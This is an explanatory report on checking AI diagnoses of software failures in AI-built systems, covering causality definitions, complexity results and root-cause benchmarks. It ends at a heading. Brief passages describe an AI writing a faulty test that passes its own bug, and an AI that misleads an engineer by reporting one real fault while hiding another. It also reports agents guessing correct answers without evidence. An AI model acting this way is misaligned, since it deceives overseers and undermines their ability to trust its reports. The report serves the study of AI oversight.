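# Checking an AI's diagnosis of an AI-built system: the verification regress

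## What a diagnosis claims, and why checking it can go on without end

Debugging means finding out why software misbehaves and fixing it. For most of the history of computing, the people who debugged a program had written it or could ask someone who had. At some companies AI now writes most of the code, and when that code fails, engineers often ask an AI what went wrong. The answer may well be right, but someone has to decide whether to believe it. If a second AI decides, its judgment is open to the same doubt. In this report, the "verification regress" is the problem that each checker's verdict seems to need another checker before anyone can trust it. A checker is any person, program or AI that accepts or rejects an explanation of a failure.

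### AI-built systems

An AI-built system is one that AI mostly designed or wrote, so possibly no person knows it in detail. It may be ordinary software, such as Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun became AI-built in May 2026, when its creator had Anthropic's model Claude translate its 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and after 11 days the project merged a change that added just over a million lines (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

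Nobody reads a million lines in 11 days, so Sumner, who works at Anthropic, relied on an existing test suite with about a million checks and on other copies of Claude to review each change. These reviewers didn't see the author's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong. The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Willison (2026) noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the translated Bun since a release of 17 June. An engineer who asks Claude Code to explain a failure is therefore using a diagnostic tool that runs on AI-written software.

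The term also covers AI systems whose code or training came largely from AI. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team behind that model used early versions of it to debug its training and diagnose its test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses what a network is failing to learn and changes the data, the objective or the architecture while training continues, so a mistaken diagnosis becomes part of the next version of the system.

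This second sense needs qualifying. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to match a training improvement that human researchers had found, and the best attempts reached 15% of the gain. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. So AI does much of the building under human direction, but the humans may still lose track of what it has built. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said, "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

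### What a diagnosis claims

An investigation starts from a symptom, the misbehaviour that somebody observed. The root cause is the fault that led to the symptom and whose removal would have prevented it. The causal path is the chain of events between them. A diagnosis names a root cause and explains how it led to the symptom, so it makes several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

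A small bug in `find`, a standard Unix program that lists files meeting given conditions, shows how they differ. People wrote both the program and the bug, but the bug is a useful example because it is short. *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) used it to introduce an experiment in which 12 practitioners debugged 27 real errors, giving the faulty locations, an explanation and a repair for each.

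The option `-mtime` selects files by age. `-mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, `-mtime +2` files more than two days old, and `-mtime 2` files exactly two days old. These rules are part of the program's specification, which states what the program is supposed to do. Without some specification, there would be no symptom to report. In May 2007, all three forms began to list the same files. Metzler (2007) reported the problem on 29 May as bug 20005 of the project that maintains `find`. A day later RB (2007), a Gentoo Linux user, reported that it had disrupted some scheduled archiving jobs, and on 31 May Youngman (2007) marked it fixed.

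Böhme and colleagues gave their participants a reproduction, meaning a way to make the failure happen again on demand. It creates three files dated one, two and three days ago and runs `find` with `-mtime -2`. The program should list yesterday's file (and the folder itself, which is new). It lists the file from two days ago instead. The causal path runs as follows:

1. The program sets a pointer, a marker of its place in the text, to the first character of `-2`, the minus sign.
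2. It calls a function named `get_comp_type`, which reads the minus sign, returns "less than", and moves the pointer one character on, to the `2`.
3. The program passes the moved pointer to another function, which calls `get_comp_type` again.
4. This time `get_comp_type` finds a digit where the sign should be, and returns "exactly".
5. `find` lists the files that are exactly two days old.

A diagnosis of this failure has to give a location, which here is the line where `get_comp_type` moves the pointer, together with the two places that call the function. The symptom would not have appeared if the function had left the pointer in place, or if the program had called it only once, so the definition of a root cause does not determine which of the two is the cause. The developer's patch doesn't settle this either, because it changed no existing line. It added one line that saves the pointer's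 original position and another that restores it before the second reading.

A diagnosis also includes the mechanism, which is what the code at that location does wrong. Here, `get_comp_type` changes something that its caller later uses, and the caller doesn't account for the change. An engineer who knew only that the trouble was "somewhere in `get_comp_type`" would know the location but not the mechanism.

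The causal path connects the mechanism to this particular wrong output, and a diagnosis can easily get it wrong and still sound right. Suppose an AI reported that `get_comp_type` fails to recognise minus signs. It would have named the correct function, and an engineer in a hurry might accept the answer. But the function does recognise the minus sign, at step 2. The diagnosis would be ungrounded, meaning that it names the right component without a correct causal path to the symptom. The original bug report is enough to show the error, because `+2` also failed, and it would have worked if only minus signs were affected.

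A diagnosis also claims, usually without saying so, that this fault was enough to produce the symptom under ordinary conditions, and that no second fault contributed. `find` might also have been miscalculating file ages, for example, but according to the bug report the plain form, `-mtime n`, gave correct results, which suggests it wasn't. That evidence is only partial, because the program never makes the "less than" comparison for `-mtime` while the sign keeps getting lost, so a fault in that comparison could stay hidden.

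Finally, a diagnosis implies a prediction about what a fix will do. If the explanation above is right, restoring the pointer before the second call should make all three forms work and break nothing else. Böhme and colleagues describe a patch that restores the pointer only when the first call has returned "less than". It fixes `-mtime -2`, the case in the reproduction, but leaves `-mtime +2` broken. This fix is plausible, meaning that it passes the available tests. A correct fix removes the fault in every case that matters and breaks nothing else. The participants' patches were often plausible but not correct.

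These claims need different kinds of evidence. Reproducing the failure shows that the symptom is real but shows little about its cause. An intervention tests the proposed cause by deliberately changing one part of the system to see whether the symptom changes as the diagnosis predicts. With `find`, an engineer could stop the program between the two calls and restore the pointer by hand. Replay, which reruns a recorded execution from a chosen step with or without a change, allows the same experiment on the run that failed. The developer's two added lines could serve as a witness, which is extra information supplied with a claim to make it quick to check, because anyone can apply the lines and repeat the three-file test. To measure how often a checker gets such questions right, researchers can use seeded faults, which they plant on purpose so that they know the correct diagnosis in advance.

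### The regress

All of this evidence needs somebody to gather it and judge it. Suppose one AI has diagnosed the `find` bug and a second AI has looked at the evidence and agreed. Whether an engineer should now believe the diagnosis seems to depend on three premises, each of which looks reasonable:

1. One should trust a diagnosis only if a checker has checked it.
2. A check counts only if one has reason to trust the checker.
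3. One has reason to trust a checker only if something has checked that checker too.

By premise 1 the diagnosis needs a check, which the second AI supplies. By premise 2 that check is worth something only if the engineer has reason to trust the second AI. By premise 3 this takes another check, and premise 2 applies to its checker too. There are only three possibilities. If every next checker is new, the chain never ends. If an earlier checker returns, the chain goes in a circle. If at some point there is no next checker, the chain stops at one that nobody has checked. By premise 3 nobody has reason to trust that last checker, which leaves every earlier check in doubt, and the diagnosis with them.

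Engineers cannot keep checking forever, because every check takes time and money. They must either reason in a circle or stop, and strictly read, the premises imply that neither justifies a diagnosis. Yet people do find bugs, and are sometimes entirely justified in believing they have. So at least one premise must be too strong. Most replies dispute the third premise by naming something that can justifiably be trusted without a further checker.

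*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a more pessimistic version, about AIs that supervise other AIs. It argues that a finite tower of supervisors always has an uncertified top, and that an infinite tower never reaches a certified base. The argument relies on undecidability, which means that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour. `find` demands much less. The engineer needs a verdict on one program and one failure, and a question that is undecidable across all programs can be easy to answer for a particular one. The formal result therefore gives little reason to despair of checking diagnoses, though the three premises cause difficulty even without it.

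The circle is more worrying than it might seem because it can look like diligence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that if an AI writes both a program and its tests, the tests inherit the AI's assumptions about what the program should do. An AI that wrongly believed `-mtime -2` to mean "exactly two days old" could write the faulty behaviour on purpose, write a test that expects it, and see the test pass. Mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and the more of them there are, the less a second opinion adds. The paper also cites evidence that language models recognise their own output and rate it more generously than human judges do.

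Having a person check a diagnosis does not automatically help. The same paper cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. They were writing code, not checking an explanation of a failure, so the result is only indirect evidence about diagnosis. Still, it is a reason to ask what a human reviewer could see before treating their review as the final check.

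### Claude as first responder at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, gives an unusually concrete description of such a chain. Anthropic's continuous integration (CI) systems automatically build and test the changes its engineers propose, and for several months Claude has been the first to respond when those systems fail. One evening, roughly 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off, that had been turned on that morning. It advised that turning the flag back off was safe. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the rules causing the system to skip the tests were gone and that the error rate was back to normal.

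This is good evidence for two parts of the diagnosis, the location (something behind that flag) and the prediction about the fix. Malhotra does not explain why the flag brought in rules that skipped tests. Nobody needed that explanation to get the tests running again, but anyone who wants to turn the flag back on will need it.

For larger incidents, one Claude agent sends others to search logs, measurements and recent changes, then combines their findings into a diagnosis. The fix is most often a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Claude then verifies that the fix worked, using many of the same tools and data connections it used to investigate. It records the incident, its root cause and its fix in `lessons.md`, which it reads at the start of every new investigation.

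The engineer on call reviews, merges and deploys the fix. Every pull request has a named human owner, and every change needs approval. Team members can also redirect an investigation while it is under way, which matters because, as Malhotra concedes, Claude does not always get it right the first time. But the formal approval is for the code change. Claude adds its explanation to `lessons.md` automatically, and Malhotra describes no comparable approval for that. If a fix works for a reason other than the stated one, the wrong reason could enter the file and become the starting point of the next diagnosis.

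In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from early 2026, Palcuie, another Anthropic engineer, describes the kind of error a check could miss. The service that runs Claude stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, and when it loses this store it has to process a great deal of text again. On the graphs, requests roughly double at the moment that errors appear. Claude, shown this pattern, repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and that the service needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. The extra load was real, but the lost store had caused it. More servers might have relieved the symptom, in which case a check of the error rate alone would have passed both the fix and the mistaken explanation.

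Anthropic reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, but Malhotra gives no figure for how often that analysis is right. Anthropic also reports that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The number of lines still matters to the person at the end of the chain, because a human must approve every one of those changes, and Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

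## Is checking a claimed cause easier than finding it?

A person at the end of a chain of AIs has time to check a diagnosis only if checking takes much less work than the investigation did. Many people expect that it does, and the theory of computation partly supports them. One run of a program can confirm that a proposed change makes the symptom disappear, but nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm, in general, that no smaller change would have worked or that no other input still fails.

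### Answers that are quick to check

Suppose someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and publishes only the product. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The checker multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with the published product, and doesn't need to know how anyone found them.

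NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that lets a checker confirm it quickly. For example, "Does this number have a divisor between 2 and some given limit?" is in NP, and the divisor is the witness. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a witness. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is the formal version of the idea that checking is easier than finding.

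A diagnosis has the same advantage only if it resembles the pair of primes in four ways. The claim must be exact enough that two honest checkers would agree on what would make it true. Whoever makes the claim must supply a witness, and the checker must have a quick way to test it. Passing the test must also establish the claim, as multiplication does for the primes, and diagnoses most often fail this last condition. For example, the incomplete patch for the `find` bug passes the three-file test just as the developer's patch does, so passing shows only that a change cures one failure, which is less than the diagnosis claims.

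### Does the intuition come from easy cases?

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that the argument from NP proves very little. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture covers only problems where it is no great surprise that checking is easier than finding. Wentworth gives a counterexample from outside NP. Anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

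Some readers answered that this example leaves out the witness, the evidence that whoever proposes an answer in NP must supply with it. A checker may therefore reject any program that comes without a readable proof that it halts. An engineer could likewise reject any diagnosis that comes without a test the engineer can run, but would then also reject some true diagnoses because nobody had found a simple test for them.

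The longest exchange under the post began with everyday examples of checking being easier than doing. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it. A critic replied that people prefer to delegate tasks whose results are easy to check, so such tasks are overrepresented in everyday experience. The critic added that reviewing looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The first commenter answered that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result.

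That chance depends on whether anyone is trying to defeat the checker. Suppose a program gives wrong output on 1% of its inputs. A checker who tries 300 random inputs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If an adversary makes the program fail on only one input out of billions, 300 random tests will almost certainly miss it. To be sure of catching the adversary, the checker has to cover all inputs, either by trying each one or by reasoning about the code. The halting example is similarly hard because the procedure has to work on any program that anyone might submit.

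Both sides accepted that it is very hard to verify that software has no security holes. Verifying a correct claim that a particular hole exists is usually much easier, because whoever found it can demonstrate an attack. I think a diagnosis contains both types of claim. "This fault produced this symptom" is like the claim that a particular hole exists, and a demonstration can support it, while "nothing else is wrong" is like the claim that there are no holes. An AI that wanted to mislead an engineer could report a real fault, demonstrate that it produced the symptom, and not mention another fault. The engineer's test would correctly pass, because the reported claim is true.

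In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreements about AI with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this question. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, and so expects that people can delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth thinks this view is badly wrong. He argues that most of the goods in his house have flaws he missed when he bought them and would have paid to avoid, and that delegated research would have such flaws too.

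A commenter under the post attributes to Christiano the more modest view that, in many important conditions, evaluating a thing is easier than making a thing of the same complexity. The household goods are only weak evidence against this view, since someone who overlooks a flaw in a chair would usually find it even harder to build a better one. But the modest view may not be enough for the verification regress, because a check can take less work than the investigation and still miss the error.

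Another comment there describes a case close to debugging. A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. The company can't test the whole product repeatedly before launching it, and its one launch fails. Even afterwards, a worker can't tell whether their own part was to blame, and isolating the faulty parts would be a large project in itself. A diagnosis here might be exact and still have no quick test, because nobody can repeat the launch with one part changed.

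### What makes an event a cause

How hard it is to check a claimed cause also depends on what "cause" means. Under the usual legal test, the "but-for" test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known case in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was equally good, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, yet her throw was plainly the cause.

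Software has the same problem whenever a second process would have done the same damage. Suppose two cleanup jobs are both set to delete a file, and the first one deletes it. If a checker replays the night with the first job switched off, the second job deletes the file instead, and a checker relying on a but-for test would wrongly conclude that the first job didn't cause the deletion.

Halpern's definition, the third in a series that began with work by Halpern and Judea Pearl in 2001, handles such cases. It uses a causal model M, a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. A context u fixes the outside circumstances. The equations contain no loops, so the context determines every other value. The notation (M, u) ⊨ ψ means that the statement ψ is true in that model and context, and [Y ← y]ψ means that ψ would be true if somebody forced Y to take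 the value y. Forcing a value this way is called an intervention. The sign ¬ means "not".

Let φ be the symptom and let X = x be the claimed cause, which may be one event or several together. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The claimed cause and the symptom both really happened.
- AC2: There is a set of variables W, whose actual values are w, and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. If somebody changed X and held W at the values it really had, the symptom would not occur.
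- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Halpern calls (W, w, x′) a witness. In the bottle example, the model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hits, and its actual value is "no" because the bottle had already shattered. Holding that variable at "no" and removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole, so Suzy's throw satisfies AC2. Billy's throw has no witness. For the cleanup jobs, the checker would keep the second job's recorded result, that it deleted nothing, and switch off the first job. The file would survive, so the first job is a cause.

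AC1 excludes some mistaken diagnoses, though it may seem too obvious to state. In the incident Palcuie described, Claude attributed errors to a rise in demand when they came from the loss of stored results. If demand did not rise, the diagnosis fails AC1, whether or not extra servers would have reduced the errors.

The definition doesn't always single out one thing to repair. In the `find` bug, the moved pointer and the second call to `get_comp_type` each count as a cause on their own. Likewise, if more servers would have prevented the errors in Palcuie's incident, having only the usual number of servers was a cause, along with the lost store. Halpern suggests supplementing the definition with judgments about what is normal. Those judgments would favour blaming the lost store over the usual number of servers, but a checker cannot get them from a test run.

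### Two faults that are each enough

Suppose a service has an expired password and a missing configuration file, either of which would stop it from starting. An AI reports only the expired password. The engineer renews it, but the service still doesn't start. The AI found a real fault, but the engineer might naturally reject the diagnosis.

Halpern analyses the same structure with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Under the modified definition, neither event is a cause by itself, because the forest would still burn without it. The two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". The two earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions count each event as a cause by itself, because they let the checker suppose that the other event did not happen.

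Under the modified definition, an AI diagnosing the service should name both faults and supply both repairs as the witness. One run with both repairs then shows that together they cure the symptom. Two more runs, each with one repair undone, show that both are needed.

The answer can also change with the model. If Halpern adds variables that record whether the fire started from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both, then the lightning and the match each become a cause under the modified definition too. He argues that this is reasonable, because someone who includes those variables evidently cares how the fire happened and not only whether it did. But two checkers who use different models can then agree on every observed fact and still reach different verdicts, without either reasoning incorrectly. Halpern also says he knows no convincing way to prove any one definition is right.

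### What mathematicians have proved

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause, under the modified definition, is NP-complete. This makes it one of the hardest questions in NP, since a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every question in the class. The result applies to checking a bare claim. If an AI reports only that a certain component caused the failure, the checker may have to search through many choices of W to find one that satisfies AC2. The checker can avoid this search if the AI also states what to change and what to hold fixed, because it is then enough to work through the equations once and see whether the symptom disappears.

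For a joint cause, the checker also has to confirm AC3, which requires that no smaller set would work. Halpern proved that this part is co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is one smaller set that works. To confirm AC3, the checker has to rule out every smaller set, and nobody knows a short proof that does this in all cases.

Deciding whether all three conditions hold is D₁ᵖ-complete. Each question in this class combines an NP question with a co-NP question, and its answer is "yes" only if both of their answers are "yes". An example is whether the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network has exactly 12 members. Proving that it does requires showing a group of 12 and establishing that there is no group of 13.

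The "updated" definition, which Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, is harder to apply. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that deciding causality under it is D₂ᵖ-complete. D₂ᵖ is built like D₁ᵖ but from two harder classes, Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that passes a quick test whatever an opponent does next?", and Π₂ᵖ contains the same questions with the yes and no answers swapped.

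The updated definition involves the opponent because it allows W to take values that it did not really have. To prevent abuse of this freedom, the definition requires the symptom to persist when X keeps its actual value, no matter which of the imagined changes to W are applied and which other variables are restored to their real values. A checker who has the witness may therefore still have to run many tests. The modified definition keeps W at its real values, so this requirement holds automatically.

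Causality can be easier to check in systems with a simpler structure. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) studied fault trees, which engineers use to describe how small failures combine into large ones. In the trees they studied, an OR gate fails if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate fails only if all of them do. Their running example is Utrecht's "fish doorbell", an underwater camera that lets the public alert a lock operator to waiting fish. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. For such trees, they proved that a computer can decide causality under the modified definition in polynomial time, without a witness.

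| Definition | General causal models | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Updated (2005) | D₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Modified (2015) | D₁ᵖ-complete, or NP-complete for a single event | Polynomial time |

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a claimed cause is a cause, given a correct model of the system. That is a large assumption for an AI-built system. Somebody has to know which components can fail and how the failures combine, and a fault tree that omits a connection can lead to a confident wrong answer.

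### An example with 20 components

In a hypothetical system with 20 components, an engineer can reset each component to a known good state. The failure is reproducible, and resetting the right set of components makes it disappear. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out the variables that AC2 allows a checker to hold fixed.

Each of the 20 components is either reset or not, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidate sets. If a run takes a minute, testing them all takes about two years. If an AI names a set of five components, the engineer can check in one run whether resetting those five is enough to make the symptom disappear.

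That run doesn't show that all five are necessary. A set of five has 30 proper non-empty subsets (2⁵ − 2), and any of them might also have cured the symptom. Ruling them out takes 30 more runs, or half an hour. A 20-part cause would need 1,048,574 runs, so checking minimality would take about as long as the original search.

The finder, too, needs the full search only in the worst case. An engineer who tried single components first, then pairs, and so on would test every set of up to five within 21,699 runs, or about 15 days. The first set that works would also be minimal, because the engineer would have already tried everything smaller.

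The numbers change much more if the system behaves like a fault tree, in which repairing a component never makes matters worse. The characterisation given by Caltais and colleagues then implies that five runs are enough to check minimality. In each run, the engineer resets four of the five components and leaves a different one faulty. If a smaller set worked, adding repairs would do no harm, so at least one of these sets of four would work too. If the symptom returns in all five runs, every component in the set is necessary.

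Finding a cause also takes few runs now. The engineer resets all 20 components and confirms that the symptom has gone, then puts the faults back one at a time, resetting a component again only if its fault brings the symptom back. After 21 runs, the components that are still reset form a minimal cause. Checking someone else's five-part answer takes six runs, so checking is still easier, but the comparison is now 21 runs to 6 instead of a million to 31. Finding *every* minimal cause may take far longer, since a system of 20 components can have as many as 184,756 of them, and Caltais and colleagues' algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

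Software often violates the assumption behind these savings. Resetting one component might cure a symptom, but resetting its neighbour too could bring the symptom back, because the neighbour's older version sends data in a format the first component can't read. The five tests of minimality could then all fail even though some pair of components would have been enough. An engineer who relies on the short test needs reason to think that repairs don't interfere with one another.

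### Claims about every input

A single failing input refutes the claim that a fix is correct, but a passing input gives little evidence about the rest. A program that reads one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. If the inputs have a fixed maximum length and the program always finishes quickly, deciding whether it handles all of them correctly is a problem in co-NP. If the inputs can be of any length, the problem is undecidable in general.

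Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding and checking claims of this kind in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They define an analyser as a procedure that takes any program and returns a statement about it, such as "this variable always lies between 1 and 5". A verifier takes a program and a statement and answers "true" or "don't know". Either one is sound if it never returns or confirms a false statement.

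They prove that one can always turn an analyser into an equally powerful verifier. The reverse depends on whether the list of possible statements is finite. If it is, one can turn any reasonable verifier into an analyser, roughly by trying each statement in turn and combining those that pass. If the list is infinite, as with all possible ranges for a variable, no general method of conversion exists. Finding is then strictly harder than checking, and extra computing time does not remove the difference.

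These theorems are about properties of programs, not causes of failures, so they apply to debugging only by analogy. If an engineer asks an AI to choose the cause from a fixed list of components, a reliable checker could in principle also find it by checking each component. The only difference is the computation required, which in the example above was already a million runs. If the engineer asks for a mechanism in free text, there is no finite list to check, so a good proposal is more useful.

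Cousot and colleagues also prove a version of Rice's theorem, which states that no sound analyser or verifier is complete for claims about a program's input and output behaviour, except in trivial cases. A checker that never endorses a false claim must therefore sometimes give an inconclusive result for a true one. This is tolerable if somebody can rewrite the code or narrow the claim until the checker can reach a verdict.

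### How far the worst case matters

Hardness results describe the worst inputs of a given size, and real failures may be much easier to check. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, translated the modified definition into logical formulas and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Their method checked claimed causes in less than five seconds on models with more than 4,000 two-valued variables, while earlier brute-force methods had handled models with fewer than 30. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues for a pessimistic conclusion, accepts that worst-case theorems do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

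A question that is easy in theory can also take a lot of work to answer in practice. The solver that Ibrahim and colleagues used works on equations already written down. Without such equations, the engineer has to experiment on the system itself, and complexity theory counts the runs but not the time or computation each one takes. If the suspected fault is in the code that trained an AI model, one run may require retraining the model. If the failure appears only occasionally, one run without it proves little.

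Some direct evidence suggests that checking is easier for AI models, though it comes from mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write proofs and then judge each step of their own work, and human annotators provided the correct verdicts. With few exceptions, the models judged a larger share of each problem's steps correctly than they had written correctly.

The size of the gap between the two scores matters more than which one is higher. A model that approved every step without reading it would score the same on both measures, because it would be right about every correct step and wrong about every incorrect one. A higher score on checking means that the model caught more bad steps than it wrongly rejected good ones, which is useful but far from reliable. A written proof also shows the checker every step, whereas a checker looking into a software failure may first have to find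 out which parts of the system were involved.

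## How much a checker must understand

Checking a diagnosis might take the same deep understanding as making one if the checker first has to find out which parts of the system were involved. That would be a problem for AI-built systems, which possibly nobody understands in detail. The understanding needed also depends on the kind of check. A reader judges only the written explanation. An auditor follows the evidence behind it, such as logs and settings, and asks for whatever is missing. An investigator could have found the fault unaided. Research from 2026 suggests that reading is a weak check, and that an auditor can catch many errors without an investigator's ability. However, only someone who knows how a particular part of the system works can spot some errors.

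### Reading, auditing and investigating

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 754 failures in two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service. Both run on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of machines. A Kubernetes "Service" finds the running copies of a program by their label and passes requests to them. In one failure, the shop's shipping Service was set to find copies labelled `shipping_service`, with an underscore, but the copies were labelled `shippingservice`, so they received no requests.

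An AI agent noticed that the Service had no copies to send requests to and saw which label the Service used to find them. It correctly reported that the copies' labels didn't match, but it had never looked at those labels. A Service can also have no copies to send requests to for other reasons, such as none running.

A reader would probably accept this diagnosis and be right by luck. An auditor would notice that the agent had looked at only one side of the mismatch, and could settle the question with one query. The auditor would need to know how Kubernetes matches labels, but nothing about shipping or the shop's code. An investigator would have had to trace a complaint about the shop to this one Service.

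For every failure, Wang and colleagues listed the facts that would support the correct diagnosis, three on average. An agent could usually establish each fact in several ways. The agents took between 5 and 16 steps on average, depending on the model and the application, so an auditor may not need many fewer queries than an agent. The auditor mostly avoids having to work out which queries matter, since a recorded failure of the ticket service has about 1,700 possible answers. If the diagnosis is false, at least one of the facts it needs will usually be missing.

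Some faults are very hard to find but easy to audit. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, discuss one from Diffusers, a library for AI models. To save time, one function merges three layers of a model into one. The three original layers stay in place, but the model no longer uses them. An engineer may then train the model with LoRA, a method that attaches small trainable parts to existing layers, and attach those parts to the original layers. Training finishes without an error and the usual measurements look normal, yet the model behaves exactly as before because training has adjusted only parts the model doesn't use. An investigator has to work out why training had no effect, whereas an auditor who already has the diagnosis can read the few lines that compute the model's output and see which layers they use.

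### Right component, wrong path

Ungrounded diagnoses are a reader's main difficulty. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) measured how common they are by testing 11 leading models on 500 failures of microservice applications, which are made up of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests. The models found at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified causal path in only 61.5%. If both figures are shares of all cases, about one in five of the correct identifications was ungrounded.

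The models recovered the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases. So a model that was partly right usually also missed a cause or named a false one. A checker who confirms one named fault and stops there will often approve an incomplete diagnosis.

To grade a causal path, researchers have to know the true one. Engineers in a real incident start from the symptom and reason backwards through the many services that might have caused it. Fang and colleagues used seeded faults, so they knew where the trouble began and could reason forwards, a method they call forward verification. A related dataset, OperationsPAI's *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (2026), contains 635 cases, each with the seeded fault, recordings of the system from before and after it, and the verified chain of effects. In one case, the fault overloads the processor of a hotel-booking system's search service. Alarms then appear at that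 service and at the frontend, and the stored path connects the two.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, describe the reconstruction in more detail for another set of 500 failures. They started from the record of which service they had disturbed and when. They then looked for the effects in the recordings, using a map of which services call which, and added a link to the path only where the data showed something abnormal. Two reviewers each accepted about 97% of the results.

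A checker who has been given a diagnosis can also reason forwards from the named fault, work out what the next service should have shown if the diagnosis were true, and check whether it did. The researchers had a large advantage because they knew their fault was real and had caused the trouble. A checker may start from a component that really was misbehaving, follow a sensible path from it, and still be wrong about what caused the symptom.

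Seeding faults is also difficult because many produce no useful failure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), which supplied the failures that Lu and colleagues studied, kept 1,430 validated cases from 9,152 attempts.

### Correct answers without the evidence

Fang and colleagues graded the path that each model gave, while Wang and colleagues graded what each agent had looked at before it answered. To pass the second test, an agent had to collect all the facts on at least one acceptable route from the symptom to the fault.

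GPT-5, one of 11 models the researchers tested, gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of cases on the shop and 29.4% on the ticket service. It was right about 68% of the time on both, so nearly half of its correct answers lacked evidence they considered necessary. In another case, an agent correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code of the shop's product catalogue. It had seen response times rise from about 2 milliseconds to about 4,000, but it never opened the code, where a line made the program wait for three seconds.

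These results might only mean that the researchers defined good evidence too narrowly. To check this, they examined 100 such investigations by three of the models. In 73, the agent stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 the evidence was ambiguous and the agent guessed. Only five reached the answer by a valid route that the researchers had missed. Guessing was probably easier than in real life, since the agents had to choose from a list of components and fault types.

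Qwen3-14B, a small model, made the opposite error in 21.7% of cases on the shop. It collected all the necessary evidence and then gave a wrong diagnosis. A checker who only confirmed that the right logs had been opened would have passed these diagnoses. Checkers therefore also have to read the evidence, which takes some understanding.

Newer tools have narrowed the gap. With the model GLM-5.1 held fixed, replacing a simple agent program with OpenAI's Codex raised the share of ticket-service investigations with complete evidence from 38% to 81%, but raised the share of correct diagnoses only from 55% to 67%. So an agent can become much easier to audit without becoming equally more accurate. Right answers and good reasons also diverge in program repair. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study called AgentLens, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the repairs that passed their tests, depending on the model, came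 from a chaotic or unverified process.

### Does the ability to find a fault include the ability to explain it?

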